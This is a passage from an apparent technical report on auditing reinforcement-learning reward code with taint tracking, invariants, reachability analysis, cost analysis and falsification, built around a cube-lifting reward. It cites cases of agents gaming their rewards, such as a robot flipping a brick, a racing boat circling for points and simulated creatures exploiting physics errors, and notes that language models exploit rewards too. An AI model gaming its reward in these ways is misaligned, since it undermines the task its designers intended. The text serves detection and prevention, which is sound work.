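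The function does not read the cube's orientation either, but the code that supplies h may do so. A simulator typically stores the position of an object's centre and the object's orientation. If the cube's centre is z metres above the table and the cube has tipped by an angle θ, the middle of its original underside is at height

h = z − 0.03 cos θ

When the cube rests on the table, z is 0.03 whether it is upright or upside down, but the formula gives h = 0 when it is upright and h = 0.06 when it is upside down. A trace that includes this line would list orientation among the variables the reward reads, which should surprise designers who wanted the bonus to depend on height alone. A random test that turns the cube over can also reveal this dependence. If the code used the height of the cube's centre instead, turning the cube over would not change h.

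A height threshold must match the point on the object whose height the code reads. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, builds a 4 cm cube with its centre 2 cm above the table and defines the goal as lifting the cube at least 2 cm above the table top. Code that compared the centre's height with 2 cm would count an untouched cube as lifted. A taint tracker would not reveal this mistake, because the code would read the same variable whether the threshold was 2 cm or the correct 4 cm.

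In Popov and colleagues' Lego task, the simulator supplied the position and orientation of both bricks, and the agent observed these along with the arm's joint angles and speeds. The paper describes a grasping reward that depended only on the brick's height, which one version measured from the wrong point. The agent flipped the brick, which suggests that this point was away from the brick's centre. If so, the point's height depended on the brick's orientation, and tracing the reward back to the simulator's variables could have revealed this before training.

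One version of the reward also gave between 0.25 and 0.5 for moving the brick towards the stacking position "while grasped". If the code used the same height test to decide whether the brick was grasped, the height would also control this part of the reward through a branch, and flipping the brick would make both parts available. The paper describes the rewards in words and doesn't specify how the code checked for a grasp.

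Popov and colleagues report two other failures that a list of variables would not explain. Some agents learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held the brick but did not stack it, because they would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. In the second case, the reward could read every relevant variable and still encourage the wrong behaviour.

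### Comparing the list with what designers intended

Designers may find a missing or unintended variable when they compare the variables the reward reads with those they meant it to use. However, the tool can hide a missing variable by falsely labeling it as read, or make the reward seem to ignore a variable it uses by missing a data flow.

It helps to trace each term of the reward separately. If the cube reward also included a small penalty for pressing the cube against the table, the list of variables for the whole reward would include contact, even though the lifting bonus doesn't depend on it. Some libraries already keep the terms separate. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, a set of reward functions for training robots, each function can supply one term.

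### Reads of data that the agent can write

Designers can also compare the variables the reward reads with those the agent can write to. Marquer and colleagues define integrity as preventing untrusted users from tampering with sensitive data. In training, the agent is the untrusted user and the reward is the sensitive data.

A robot is supposed to affect d and h by moving the cube. The reward code is at fault if the agent can also change the reward another way, such as by overwriting the stored position of the goal. Similarly, a grader has to read the model's answer, so some data that the model wrote always reaches the score. Designers can label everything the model can write and look for routes to the score that bypass the answer, such as through the reference solution. Storing the reference solution where the model cannot write to it removes that route.

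Missed flows matter more than false labels in this comparison, because they can hide a fault, while false labels only waste time. Pysa lets users reduce false alarms by naming "sanitizers", functions after which it stops following the data. Designers could name the function that checks an answer's format as a sanitizer, but Pysa would then also miss any faulty influence that passes through it.

### Influence without size or direction

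A label shows that a variable may matter, but not how much. Copik and colleagues note that if a loop's number of passes carries the label p, it could grow with p, p² or the logarithm of p. A label also does not show the direction of the effect. If the designers wrote `h < 0.05` by mistake, the labels would be the same, but the robot would earn the bonus for leaving the cube on the table.

Taint tracking also can't confirm that a program performs a check before it acts. Facebook gives the example of a web program that should delete an account only if the requester is an administrator. Pysa can follow the request to the function that deletes the account, but can't confirm that the program checked the requester's permission first. The same problem arises with code that should give a reward only after checking the grip.

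For the cube reward, an optimising solver can measure each variable's influence by maximising the difference in reward between the two copies. The reward can change by up to 99.5 when only d changes, 10 when only h changes, 3 when only v changes and 2.94 when only e changes.

Derivatives take less computation, but they fail for thresholds. The derivative of the cube reward with respect to h is 0 everywhere except at 0.05, where it does not exist, so h would appear to have no effect. A tool by She and colleagues trains a neural network to imitate a program from recorded runs, then uses the network's derivatives to estimate which input bytes matter. Because the imitation is smooth, it can turn a sudden jump into a steep slope. On six real programs, the tool identified the influential bytes with an average accuracy of 68%, a 10% improvement on the best of three rule-based trackers. Those inputs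 were bytes in files, so the result may not apply to simulator variables.

### Tracing through a simulator

Tracing further back, through the simulator's update step, soon marks almost every variable. The robot's elbow angle affects the position of its hand, the hand may push the cube, and the cube's position determines d. A static tracker that cannot determine which objects touch must treat any of them as possibly touching. After one update, d may therefore carry the labels of nearly every joint angle, mass and friction setting.

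The simplest solution is to stop tracing at the simulator's outputs and treat each one as a source. Designers who need to know how variables affect each other inside the simulator can run it twice from states that differ in one variable. For example, if the hand is far from the cube, a small change in the elbow's angle will leave the cube's next position the same in both runs.

A tracker also needs a model of which inputs can affect which outputs for any function it cannot analyse. If the model omits an input, the final list may omit it too. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) checks such models against the functions they replace, and its evaluation covered 2,535 methods. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) found that handwritten models of outside functions removed some false alarms, although precision for dynamic languages such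 as Python still needed improvement.

### Python arrays and dynamic attributes

Python code often gives several names to the same memory (aliasing). In a humanoid training task from the robotics library Rofunc, the variable for joint positions is a view of a larger array that also contains joint speeds. The physics engine refreshes that array, so the positions change without any assignment to their variable. A tracker must treat the refresh as a change to both the array and the position variable.

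A tracker that keeps one set of labels for the whole array makes the opposite error and reports speeds even when the reward reads only joint positions. The same task stores the robot's overall position, orientation and velocity in one array. If a simulator stored the cube's data this way, the tracker would report that a reward reading only the height of the cube's centre also read its orientation. Designers who meant the reward to check orientation would then not notice that it doesn't.

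Su and colleagues reduced this problem in C programs by keeping separate labels for parts of an object even when the program accesses an array inside it. This reduced warnings by 3.9% across 197 test programs and increased running time by 0.8%. Pysa sometimes labels a whole object because tracking many attributes separately would take too long.

Python code can also look up an attribute by a name supplied at run time, as in `getattr(state, name)`, where `name` comes from a settings file. Without the value of `name`, a static tool cannot identify which variable the reward reads. Isaac Lab attaches reward functions through configuration objects, so a tracker that starts at the training loop may not find them. Starting from each reward function avoids that problem.

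### Measured accuracy

No published study appears to have measured how accurately taint analysis works on reward code, and most accuracy figures for Python concern security faults. A tool by Copik and colleagues addresses a similar problem in scientific programs, which may have dozens of parameters. It finds the parameters that can affect running time.

Gu and colleagues compared PyFlow with eight other tools on 240 artificial programs, half of them faulty, and on real projects with 108 known faults. The table shows the results for PyFlow and four of the other tools.

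| Tool | Precision, artificial | Recall, artificial | Precision, real | Recall, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pysa | 60.0% | 2.5% | no reports | 0% |
| CodeQL | 84.5% | 40.8% | 72.3% | 31.8% |
| Semgrep | 83.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Snyk | 91.2% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 11.9% |
| PyFlow | 83.7% | 85.8% | 71.2% | 48.1% |

Four tools had higher precision than PyFlow on the artificial programs in Gu and colleagues' results, although their paper says PyFlow had the best. PyFlow had the highest recall on both the artificial and the real programs, but it did not finish within ten minutes on 45 of the 206 real program versions. It missed 17 faults in the artificial programs because its models of library functions were incomplete and because some programs constructed attribute names while running. About half of the programs in each set had no fault, so precision could be lower on code where faults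 are rare.

*An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) introduced two test sets and found that eight existing tools together detected only 66.7% of the real faults. Running several tools therefore helps, but still misses a third of the faults.

Pysa did much better at Facebook, where it detected 44% of the security issues that engineers found in Instagram's server code in the first half of 2020. Of the 330 issues it reported in proposed changes, 150 were false alarms, a precision of 55%. Part of the difference may come from configuration, since Gu and colleagues used each tool's default settings. Reward designers would have to write their own settings anyway, because no default list of sources includes the simulator's variables.

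Expert configuration may also explain the results of Marquer and colleagues. Their tool found all 108 faults in a test set from 82 Python packages and gave one false alarm, while the best of four other tools found about 60%. Marquer's tool relies on precise definitions of each kind of fault, and the team supplied both the definitions and the test set.

Results vary as much in other languages. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) introduces TaintTyper, which found every real problem that two other tools found in a set of Java programs. One of those tools, P/Taint, reported 6 real problems and 50 false alarms.

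Tracing what a reward function reads can be easier than tracing a security fault, because the function may be only a few lines long, while security faults often involve data that passes through many functions. Designers can make tracing easier by passing the function only the variables it needs. If `reward(d, v, e, h)` uses no global variables and calls no outside code, its first line lists everything it can read. If the function receives the simulator's whole state instead, someone has to trace which parts it uses.

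## Restricting the analysis to states the environment can reach

The interval analysis and the solver treated the four ranges in the cube reward as independent, so they allowed combinations of values that no robot could produce. One example is the witness with a reward of 110, in which d = 0 and h = 0.06. Knowing which variables the reward reads is not enough to exclude such combinations, because it does not show which values occur together.

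### One inequality and the false alarm

The goal lies on the table, d is the straight-line distance from the cube's underside to the goal, and h is the height of that same underside. If x and y are the horizontal offsets from the goal, then

d = √(x² + y² + h²) ≥ h

This inequality is an invariant, true in every reachable state. The witness violates it, since a cube 6 cm above the table is at least 6 cm from the goal.

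The bonus requires h to be above 0.05, so d must also be above 0.05, and the closeness term must be below 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The table shows how this limit changes the largest possible reward, with and without the earlier assumption that the motors' effort is at least twice the hand's speed.

| Facts supplied | Maximum without the bonus | Maximum with the bonus | Overall maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
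| ranges only | 103 | 113 | 113 |
| e ≥ 2v | 100.43 | 110.43 | 110.43 |
| d ≥ h | 103 | just under 29.7 | 103 |
| both | 100.43 | just under 27.1 | 100.43 |

With d ≥ h alone, the maximum falls below the alarm limit of 105. For a solver, adding this condition to the formula is enough. It is not enough for an interval analyser, because the code computes the closeness term before it tests h, and finding afterwards that d is above 0.05 does not narrow the interval already computed for that term. The designers can run the analysis twice, once for each side of the threshold, and set the lower bound of d to 0.05 in the run for the higher values of h.

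The invariant removes only impossible inputs. An upside-down cube half a metre from the goal has d = 0.5 and h = 0.06, which satisfies d ≥ h, so the analysis still includes this state, where the reward is just under 12 per step.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Designers rarely know in advance which invariants they will need. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced a method in 2000, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, that looks for them on demand. It is a loop:

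1. Check the property against a loose description of the possible states. If there is no counterexample, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, find out whether the real system can produce the counterexample. If it can, the fault is real.
3. If it cannot, find a fact that rules the counterexample out, add the fact to the description and return to step 1.

Suppose the designers of the cube reward choose a stricter limit of 102. The solver first returns the witness with reward 110. That state is geometrically impossible, so the designers add the constraint d ≥ h. The next witness might be d = 0, h = 0, v = 3 and e = 0, which has reward 103. If the hand cannot move that fast with its motors off, the designers add e ≥ 2v. On the third check, the solver finds no witness because the maximum reward is now 100.43.

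The new fact has to exclude more than the single counterexample. If the designers excluded only the point d = 0, h = 0.06, the solver could return d = 0.001 next, and the loop might never end. Automatic versions usually derive the fact from the proof that the counterexample is impossible, but with continuous variables the loop may still never end.

For a robot, step 2 is the hardest because it depends on the simulator as well as the reward code. An optimiser can search for a simulated run that enters the state, which proves that the state is reachable if one is found. If the search fails, the state may still be reachable.

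### Where invariants come from

Designers can write an invariant by hand in minutes, but it can be wrong if they misunderstand the code. If d were the horizontal distance to the goal, a robot holding the cube 6 cm above the goal would produce d = 0 and h = 0.06, and it could actually earn the reward of 110. The designers can test for this mistake by placing the cube in thousands of random poses and comparing the values of d and h that the simulator returns. This tests the geometry, but not whether the robot can move the cube into those poses.

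Tools can also infer invariants from logged runs. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, starts with many candidate formulas, such as x ≤ y, and discards those that the log contradicts. The remaining formulas are true of the log but not necessarily of the program, so the method is unsound. If an untrained agent never lifts or tips the cube, its log would support the false invariant h ≤ 0.05. An analysis that assumed this invariant would find no state that earns the bonus, and so would miss the tipping trick. Even a large log has this problem. If random behaviour enters a state once in a million episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of missing it, while a trained agent may enter it in every episode.

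The sound option is a proof from the dynamics, the rules by which one state follows another. A proof by induction shows that the invariant holds in every starting state and that, if it holds before a step, it still holds afterwards whatever the agent does. For systems that change continuously, the proof can use rates of change. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give an example from chemistry in which three concentrations obey

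x′ = −αx + βyz
y′ = αx − βyz − γy²
z′ = γy²

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so x + y + z never changes. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this in half a second for all values of α, β and γ. Four numerical tools instead enclosed all the states the system could reach. They took between 69 and 6,287 seconds for each choice of constants, and could only confine the sum to a narrow interval.

### Computing the reachable states

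Reachability analysis is useful when nobody can find such a formula. The tool starts with the set of permitted initial states, computes a set containing every state the system can enter during the next short interval, and repeats this up to a time limit. Any condition that holds throughout these sets is an invariant up to that limit. As *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes, the exact reachable set cannot in general be computed, so tools use over-approximations.

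Many tools describe each set of reachable states with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval for its error. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x², where x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25. For times t up to 1/8, they propose the polynomial z + z²t with an error of at most 0.125 in either direction. Substituting this into the equation and integrating gives a new error between −0.047 and 0.082. Because this interval lies inside the proposed one, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution stays within the proposed bounds.

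Geretti and colleagues ran several tools on seven benchmark problems. The table gives times in seconds for the four numerical tools on some of these problems.

| Problem | Changing quantities | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car following a planned path | 10 | no result | 150 | 357 | 168 |
| enzyme model, starts within ±0.01 | 7 | 35 | 9.1 | 12 | 5.5 |
| enzyme model, starts within ±0.1 | 7 | 305 | 242 | 1,942 | 5.1 |
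| spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | no result | 35 | 147 | 110 |

Widening the starting range of the enzyme model tenfold made three of the tools about 9 to 160 times slower. Reward designers usually want wide starting ranges because they randomise where the objects begin. The next edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), included six tools and again used seven problems.

Reachability tools can contain errors. Qian and Platzer wrote a checker for results based on Taylor models and applied it to 17 results from three tools. The checker accepted all 8 results from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from JuliaReach and Flow\*, including JuliaReach's result for the enzyme model, where it had been the fastest tool. A rejection means that the tool's argument fails, though the bounds may still be correct. But Qian and Platzer also found wrong bounds for the equation x′ = x². The solver that JuliaReach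 uses returned an upper bound about 0.000002 below the true value, and Flow\* reported that a limit was safe although the exact solution exceeds it. Errors this small would affect a reward only near a limit or a threshold.

### Contacts, tolerances and closed simulators

None of the seven problems involves solid bodies pushing on each other, which is most of what happens in the cube task. Each of the cube's four bottom corners can be clear of the table, stuck to it or sliding on it. That gives 81 combinations, not counting contact with the fingers, and different equations apply in each. If the cube's position is uncertain, the computed set includes some states where the cube has already hit the table and others where it has not, so the tool must follow both groups and later merge them.

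Even one switch can make reachable states too hard to compute. In the spacecraft problem, the craft may abort its approach at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes. Ariadne could not finish the analysis because it generated too many possible trajectories and had no way of recombining them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes reachable sets as difficult to compute efficiently for non-linear systems with such switches. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) notes that formal tools commonly require simple models, and that a sufficiently precise model is usually unavailable for robotic contact tasks with complex dynamics.

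A simulator also follows its equations only approximately. It advances in finite steps, and its contact solver typically stops once the remaining error is below a tolerance, so a cube can sink slightly into the table before the solver pushes it out. A proof about the exact equations does not cover the states these errors create. Karl Sims's swimming creatures, described earlier, exploited such errors.

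If the simulator is available only as compiled code, the tool may have no equations to analyse. The designers can run the simulator, but that shows only some of the states it can reach. Invariants that follow from geometry, such as d ≥ h, avoid most of these difficulties because they do not depend on how the cube moves.

### How many alarms come from missing invariants

Researchers have measured this problem in C programs. A function usually relies on conditions that its callers guarantee, and *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) warns that an error found by analysing a function alone may need an input that the full program never supplies. *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution* (Ramos and Engler, 2015) presents UC-KLEE, a tool that starts at any chosen function and treats its inputs as unknown. Ramos and Engler call these inputs under-constrained because the callers' guarantees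 are missing. UC-KLEE does not support symbolic floating-point arithmetic, so it could not analyse the cube reward, but it has the same problem as an analyser that is given only the reward function.

Ramos and Engler ran the tool for an hour on each of 811 patches to BIND, a domain name server, and OpenSSL, an encryption library, to look for crashes that the patch had introduced.

| Reports of new crashes | BIND | OpenSSL |
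|---|---|---|
| before filtering | 2,446 | 1,423 |
| after adding handwritten invariants | 1,419 | 1,286 |
| after an automatic filter as well | 35 | 25 |
| confirmed as real | 3 | 5 |

Only about one in 480 of the original reports was a confirmed fault. The true share could be higher, because Ramos and Engler inspected only the reports left after automatic filtering and would have missed any real faults among those discarded.

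The filter kept errors that must occur whenever the branches taken in the function or its caller lead to the faulty code. For example, a function might dereference a pointer right after checking that it is null. The equivalent in reward code would be dividing by e inside a branch that runs only when e is 0.

The handwritten invariants took about 400 lines of code for BIND and 60 for OpenSSL. A one-line invariant for BIND, that the recorded length of a buffer never exceeds its real size, removed 623 reports. Like d ≥ h, it relates two inputs that the tool had treated as independent.

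The proportion of false alarms also varied from program to program. In a separate experiment, UC-KLEE searched for memory leaks without handwritten invariants to suppress false alarms, and 2.2% of its reports for BIND were false, compared with 90.1% for OpenSSL. The number of false alarms a given reward function would produce therefore cannot be predicted from these figures.

More recent work uses the same kind of execution to check another tool's warnings. In *A Compilation-based Under-Constrained Execution Engine*, Yin, Li and colleagues started with 147,643 warnings that an analyser had given about the Linux kernel. Developers had confirmed or patched 52 of them. With a limit of two minutes per warning, the new engine processed 63,957 of the warnings, about three times as many as an engine based on the older technology. It also confirmed at least 15 more faults that developers had since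 patched.

### When the simulator breaks an invariant

An invariant that holds in the physical world can fail in the simulator. Suppose the code reads d before each physics step and h after it. If the robot lifts the cube straight up from the goal at 3 m/s and a step lasts 20 milliseconds, the code reads d = 0 and h = 0.06. No real cube can be in that state, but the robot receives a reward of at least 110. An analysis that assumed d ≥ h would report a maximum of 103.

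The inequality e ≥ 2v is riskier still. A simulated hand can gain speed without motor effort when the contact solver pushes it out of an object it has sunk into. In the altered reward without the "+ 1", the speed term is v/e. If the designers assume e ≥ 2v, this term cannot exceed 1/2 for a moving hand, and the analysis rules out an infinite reward. But if the solver throws the hand off the table while the motors are off, e is 0 and the reward is still infinite. Agents do find errors of this kind, as did the simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

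If a true invariant is left out, someone has to spend time examining each impossible witness. The omission can also hide faults, because designers who tire of the alarm at 113 may raise the limit to 115, which would let a real reward of 112 pass. Assuming a false invariant produces no warning, and the designers may discover the fault only after paying for a training run, or not at all.

Which error is worse depends on the project. A five-line reward function produces few witnesses, so the designers can omit doubtful assumptions. A function with fifty inputs may produce so many impossible witnesses that nobody reads them. A missed fault also matters less in a short simulation that is easy to repeat.

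Designers can also report both results instead of choosing one. For the cube, the maximum is 113 for any inputs in range and 103 if d ≥ h. The training program can check that d ≥ h at every step, with a small allowance for rounding, and stop if the check fails. The agent will already have reached the faulty state by then, but the designers will know that the bound of 103 no longer applies.

UC-KLEE offers a weaker kind of assumption that applies only if the path so far permits it. Ramos and Engler used it to assume that a lock is free when BIND tries to take it. This removed false alarms about locks that might already be held when the function starts. It did not hide a real fault in which the function took the same lock twice, because on that path the lock was certainly already held.

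### Small rewards that repeat

A correct bound on the reward for each step can miss a fault that depends on repetition. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats and did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. A range check on single rewards would not have caught this, because every hit earned the game's normal reward.

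Cost analysis can bound the total reward instead. Engineers use it to bound the time or memory a program needs, by bounding the number of passes through each loop and the amount each pass uses. When it is applied to reward, the invariant d ≥ h lowers the earlier bound on a 100-step episode of the cube task from 11,300 to 10,300, which is still too loose to show much about repetition.

A more precise version gives each state s a budget Φ(s), which is never negative, and requires every step from s to a next state s′ to satisfy

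reward ≤ Φ(s) − Φ(s′)

Each reward must come out of the budget, so the total reward in an episode cannot exceed the budget of its starting state. If a robot earns 1 point for each of five objects it puts in a bin, the number of objects outside the bin works as a budget and limits the total to 5, as long as objects never leave the bin. If the robot can take an object out again, that step earns nothing but raises the budget, which breaks the rule. No other budget works, because the robot can keep removing an object and putting it back for another point. Targets that reappear in a boat race have the same effect.

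Such a loop is a positive-reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state with a total reward above zero. If an environment has finitely many states, an algorithm can treat them as points in a graph, with the possible steps as links between them and the rewards, with their signs reversed, as the lengths of those links. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then detects whether a reachable positive-reward cycle exists. If there is none, a valid budget exists.

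Charging the robot 1 point for removing an object would bring the cycle's total to zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards built this way, as the change in some score of the state, do not alter which behaviour is best. (Their formula includes an adjustment for training methods that give later rewards less weight.)

Many cycles with positive reward are intended, such as a walking robot repeating its stride. In the cube task every reward is positive, so every cycle is too, and the designers have to compare the average reward per step. A cube resting upright at the goal earns 100 per step, while an upside-down cube half a metre away earns about 12, so the intended cycle earns more reward over a long episode. But if reaching the goal ended the episode with a single reward of 100, nine steps with the cube upside down at that distance would earn more.

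To apply these methods to a simulator, the analyser has to ignore any clock in the state, because a clock prevents states from recurring. It must also group similar states, since positions and speeds rarely return to exactly the same values. A cycle between groups may not correspond to any real run. Counterexample-guided refinement can remove such false cycles, but only if the analyser can analyse the simulator's steps. There appears to be no published evaluation of cost analysis or cycle search on reinforcement learning reward code.

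The shortest cycles, in which nothing moves, need much less. The next state is the same as the present one, so the reward code alone determines what the agent earns by waiting. When a cube lies flat on the table with nothing holding it, the center of its original bottom face is at a height of 0, 3 or 6 cm, depending on which face is down. If the designers add these three heights to the solver's formula, set v and e to 0, and search for a resting state that earns the bonus, the only solution is the upside-down cube.

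## Searching simulations for episodes with undeserved reward

The solver found that the upside-down cube earns the bonus at rest, but a formula for the reward cannot show whether the robot can tip the cube over. To find out, designers can run the simulator many times and let an optimiser choose the robot's actions based on the results of earlier runs. Engineers developed this method, called falsification, for cars, aircraft and other computer-controlled machines, which are often too complex for a proof but easy to simulate. A falsification tool starts from a written requirement, such as a speed limit, and varies the machine's inputs until a run breaks the requirement or the tool has used its allotted runs.

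### How close a run comes to breaking a requirement

If a test returns only pass or fail, the optimiser has nothing to compare until the first failure. Falsification tools therefore use requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and compute a number for each run, its robustness. A positive robustness means that the run meets the requirement, a negative one means that it violates it, and the size of the number is the margin. The optimiser tries to push the number below zero. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard definition, which leads to these rules:

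| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| A and B | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| A or B | the larger of the two robustness values |
| always A, during some period | the smallest robustness of A at any moment in the period |
| eventually A, during some period | the largest robustness of A at any moment in the period |

The running example is a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that time. The inputs are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the tool interpolates between them. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, so the robustness is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and the robustness of −0.2 indicates a violation. An optimiser could detect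 from the first result alone that it was close to a violation.

The rules compare numbers without regard to their units. Suppose a robot must keep an object at least 0.1 m above the floor and its motors' effort below 40. The height margin will be a fraction of a metre, while the effort margin may be 20 or 30. The height margin is therefore nearly always smaller, and the optimiser gets almost no information about effort. Dividing each margin by the range of its variable reduces the problem.

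### An objective with two parts

An audit of a reward has to find runs that break the requirement and still earn a high return. An ordinary falsifier searches only for runs that break the requirement, so it would also report a robot that never moves. That robot fails to lift the cube, but its failure is not a fault in the reward code.

For the cube, the designers might require that at some step of the episode the gap between the table and the cube's lowest point is at least 1 cm. If g₁ to gₙ are the gaps at each step, the robustness is

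ρ = max(g₁, …, gₙ) − 0.01

A finite run generally cannot refute a claim that something will eventually happen, because it might still happen later. But an episode has a last step, so a run of the full episode can refute such a claim.

The designers want the action sequence with the highest return R among those with ρ below zero. They can give each run this score and have the optimiser maximise it:

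S = R, if ρ < 0
S = −ρ, if ρ ≥ 0

Every reward in the cube task is positive, so a run in which the cube stays on the table always scores higher than one in which the robot lifts it. (If rewards could be negative, the designers would add a constant to R.) *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar two-stage score for finding a system's most likely failure. The score depends on how close the run came to failing or, if it did fail, on how probable the run is.

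Here are two invented runs of five steps each. The cube stays half a metre from the goal. The rewards exclude the speed term, which adds at most 3 per step.

| Step | Tipping: h | Tipping: gap | Tipping: reward | Lifting: h | Lifting: gap | Lifting: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 11.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 11.96 |
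| 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 11.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 11.96 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0 | 11.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 11.96 |

Both runs have a return of 39.8. The tipping run has ρ = 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, so its score is 39.8. The lifting run has ρ = 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so its score is −0.05. A robot that does nothing for five steps scores 9.8, which gives the designers a baseline for judging whether 39.8 is suspicious.

The audit works because the reward does not read the gap. If the designers had written the requirement in terms of h, the upside-down cube would have met it, and the optimiser would have moved away from the fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same argument about language models. When a model exploits its reward, the reward goes up, so detecting the exploit takes a separate check of what the model did.

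In a full-length episode, the search would probably first find a different behaviour, pushing the upright cube along the table to the goal. This earns 100 per step once the cube arrives, though the cube never leaves the table. The designers asked for the cube to be carried, so they have to decide whether pushing is a fault. If they don't mind it, they can change the requirement to "lift the cube or bring it within 10 cm of the goal". The robustness is then either the old ρ or 0.1 minus the smallest distance to the goal, whichever is larger. The highest-reward behaviour that still fails the requirement is to leave the cube upside down just over 10 cm from the goal, which earns about 19 per step, compared with 9 for an upright cube in the same place.

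### Choosing the next run

Describing the actions of an arm with seven joints over 100 steps takes 700 numbers. Falsification tools usually reduce this by choosing values at a few control points and filling in the rest, as with the car's throttle. Ten control points per joint would leave 70 numbers. The search then can't produce movements that change direction between control points, so it would miss a trick that depends on rapid twitching, like the one Karl Sims's swimming creatures used. Some tools vary the number of control points during the search.

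| Method | How it chooses the next run | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| random search | draws every run from the same distribution | fast simulators, common faults |
| cross-entropy | draws a batch, keeps the best runs and moves the distribution towards them | fast simulators |
| CMA-ES | does the same, but also learns which inputs should change together | tens of inputs that interact |
| Bayesian optimisation | fits a statistical model to past scores, then tries inputs where the model predicts a good score or is very uncertain | slow simulators with few inputs |
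| tree search | extends promising partial runs, action by action | simulators that can save and restore a state |

(CMA-ES stands for "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy".) Corso and colleagues point out that methods of the last kind can reuse the beginning of a run, but may need enormous trees for long episodes, and that most handle randomness in the simulator badly.

The bonus in the cube reward is hard for any of these methods to find because the reward jumps at a threshold. Runs that nearly tip the cube score about the same as runs that leave it alone. Designers can smooth the jump by temporarily adding a multiple of the robustness of "eventually h > 0.05" to the score. The robustness rises as the cube tips, so the optimiser can make progress before the cube reaches the threshold.

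S-TaLiRo and Breach are two of the older falsification toolboxes. Both work with models in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, and restrict the inputs to a few control points before passing the problem to an optimiser. Several newer tools build on them. Designers whose simulator runs in Python can use Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure rather than just any failure. It scores each run by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the disturbances chosen at each step, such as gusts of wind, and it subtracts a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the highest-scoring run is the most likely failure. For a reward audit, the disturbances could be the robot's actions, with probabilities taken from the untrained agent. The search would then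 look for the exploit that the agent is most likely to find by chance early in training.

### Results from the yearly competition

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the reachability timings in the previous section, also has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. Most tools had ten trials for each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers re-ran the reported inputs where their checking program supported the model.

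For four of the requirements, the table shows the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the current run and sometimes accepts a worse one. ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a tree search over the parts of the requirement, which also avoids the problem of mismatched units. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation here, and GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs.

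| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (1) |
| car stays below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine turns slowly | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 9 (317) |
| engine's fuel mixture settles after a throttle jump | 0 | 9 (242) | 10 (2.5) | 10 (102) | 10 (1.3) |
| pacemaker gives 8 to 15 pulses in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | 0 | 10 (201) | 10 (4.8) |

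These numbers do not give a fair ranking, because the ATheNA team wrote hints for each requirement after studying the model, and Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. ForeSee found the fuel fault almost at once but never found the pacemaker fault, so designers with time for two searches should probably use two different methods.

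Random search did well for its simplicity. Excluding five artificially generated models, the competition had 24 requirements for inputs in a fixed format. Random search broke 15 of them in all ten trials and five in none. The speed limit is one of those five, because breaking it takes nearly full throttle at several settings in a row, which random numbers rarely produce. The language model tried full throttle first, as a person would. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report similar results for their own tool, which gives a language model the names of the inputs and outputs and tells it when each run came closest to a violation. Their tool needed fewer simulations on average than the other tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and for six it typically succeeded on the first attempt. The benchmarks are public, so the language models' training data may have included them.

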